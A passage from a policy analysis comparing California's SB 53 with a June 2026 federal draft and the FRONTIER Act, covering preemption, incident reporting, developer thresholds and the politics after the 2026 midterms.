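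The basic transparency report would probably still be required, since a company must publish it only when it releases a model. The risk summaries in the same report are harder to classify. They are also due at release, but they describe earlier testing, and SB 53 ties them to the framework. If the framework requirement were overridden, a company might have little left to summarize.

Whether the draft would override California's requirement for confidential summaries of risk from internal use depends on the meaning of "deploy." Section 121 defines it as making a model available "for use, copying, or combination with other software," while the rest of the draft specifies making it available to a third party. If giving a model to a company's own engineers counts as deploying it, California could still ask about the risks. Otherwise, internal use counts as development, and the draft would override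 the state requirement. The sponsors may not have intended the difference, and changing a few words would resolve it.

The duty to report incidents to California would depend on whether the model had been released. If an unreleased model escaped during testing, its developer could argue that the duty didn't apply because California was regulating development. If the same model escaped a year after its release, the duty would apply. This is an odd result for a law on catastrophic risk, because a model can do as much damage just before its release as just after.

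SB 53's whistleblower provisions would probably survive because they govern how companies treat employees, not how they train models. The draft adds its own protection, which, unlike SB 53's, covers contractors. But it protects only those who report a violation of federal law on AI, so an engineer who thought a lawful model was dangerous would still need SB 53.

| SB 53 provision | Effect of the June draft | Nearest federal provision in the draft |
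|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Mostly falls | Almost the same duty, after up to a year |
| Publish basic facts at release | Probably survives | Similar report |
| Publish risk summaries at release | Unclear | Same, for every developer with revenue above $50 million |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | Unclear | A confidential channel, but no duty to use it |
| Report incidents before release | Probably falls | 15 days, with a wider definition |
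| Report incidents after release | Probably survives | Same as before release |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Unclear for unreleased models | Covers only transparency reports and knowing falsehoods |
| Protect whistleblowers | Probably survives | Adds contractors, but covers only violations of federal law |
| CalCompute | Survives | A national computing resource for researchers |

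Bonta's suit against OpenAI could continue, because he relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws that apply to all businesses. The draft would do far more damage to the audits Illinois has scheduled for 2028, which mostly examine work companies do before release.

### Who supported the draft and who opposed it

Four other House members joined the release: Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California. Peters had signed the 2024 letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that Trahan faced significant pushback over the preemption clause before the text came out.

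House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That headline overstates the clause's effect on consumer protections, since the clause spares general consumer law and rules on how businesses use AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, raised an objection that fits the text better. He argues in Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026) that a federal framework is no reason to stop states from adopting their own protections. His point is strongest for rules that no state has written yet. Under the draft, California could not have responded to the Hugging Face break-in by requiring safer testing of unreleased models, because such testing is plainly part of development.

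The sponsors' best reply is that the states had not required such testing either, and that audits every six months would improve safety more than anything in SB 53. Bullock thought the safety rules were good but the preemption was too broad.

Anthropic has called for narrow preemption, which would leave in place many state AI laws, such as those on hiring, chatbots and deepfakes, but not necessarily SB 53. A federal law that overrode only state rules on frontier safety would be narrow by most standards, and SB 53 is the best-known of those rules.

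### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced only the frontier safety part of the June draft, as a stand-alone bill called the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). They introduced it on July 23, a week after Hugging Face announced the attack. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day and lists no later action.

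The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would fix several weaknesses in both SB 53 and the June draft. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, and any loss of control would still count as an incident. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by promising very little.

The bill also classifies developers by both revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over three years. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their frameworks. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would need an outside judgment on whether their frameworks were adequate.

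The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold addresses the trade associations' complaint that a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A startup with $400 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in AI spending is exempt from SB 53's heaviest duties but would be subject to the federal ones. A frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue and only $800 million in AI spending over three years must publish a framework under SB 53 but would not have to under the FRONTIER Act.

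The federal law would still not cover models trained efficiently enough to fall below its computing threshold, including the Claude models that fall below SB 53's threshold. The Commerce official could raise the federal threshold but not lower it to include them. California can lower its own threshold by passing a bill, provided that Congress leaves it that power.

The main dispute over the bill is whether it would override state laws such as SB 53. Its sponsors say in a summary quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state regulations. The advocacy group ARI responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). On November 19 Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws stand, which would mean Obernolte giving up much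 of what he spent months trying to get. Under that approach, a developer with $600 million in revenue would still have to meet California's framework requirement, Illinois would keep any audit rules that went further than the federal ones, and companies would follow the 72-hour federal deadline instead of California's 15-day one.

### After the midterms

Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. The annual defense bill is the most likely way to pass a preemption clause before then. As of early December 2026, the bill is not publicly known to contain one, though negotiators can add provisions late.

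Amodei has asked for a much stronger federal law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, still an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," the same charge the White House made against state safety laws in the leaked draft of its order. SB 53 lacks most of these measures, so companies could obey both laws, and California's would survive unless Congress expressly overrode it.

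Democrats won both the House and the Senate on November 3, flipping at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to the Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). From January, their committee chairs will decide which AI bills get a hearing, so a moratorium like the one of 2025 has almost no chance. Trahan's position has changed with the balance of power. In June she accepted three years of preemption to get a Republican partner, but two weeks after the election she proposed a federal floor. She has since argued that voters backed AI guardrails and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them, in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026).

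They still cannot pass a law alone. Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Even with those numbers they would fall short:

| Task | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
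|---|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 261 | 29 |

The veto override figures assume that every member votes. A frontier safety bill could plausibly win the votes of four Republican senators. Overriding a veto is much less likely, so Trump can probably insist on some preemption as a condition of signing the bill.

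Hashim nevertheless predicted that a bill regulating frontier models would pass in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). The same article cites the journalist Casey Newton's warning that Congress also promised to regulate social media after 2016 and never passed meaningful rules. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to persist after the midterms but thinks a federal standard is possible. Democrats could offer Trump the three-year limit from the June draft, which would suspend parts of SB 53 without ending them. They could also restrict preemption to duties that federal law replaces, and delay it until the federal versions take effect. That would close the one-year gap and preserve California's whistleblower rules.
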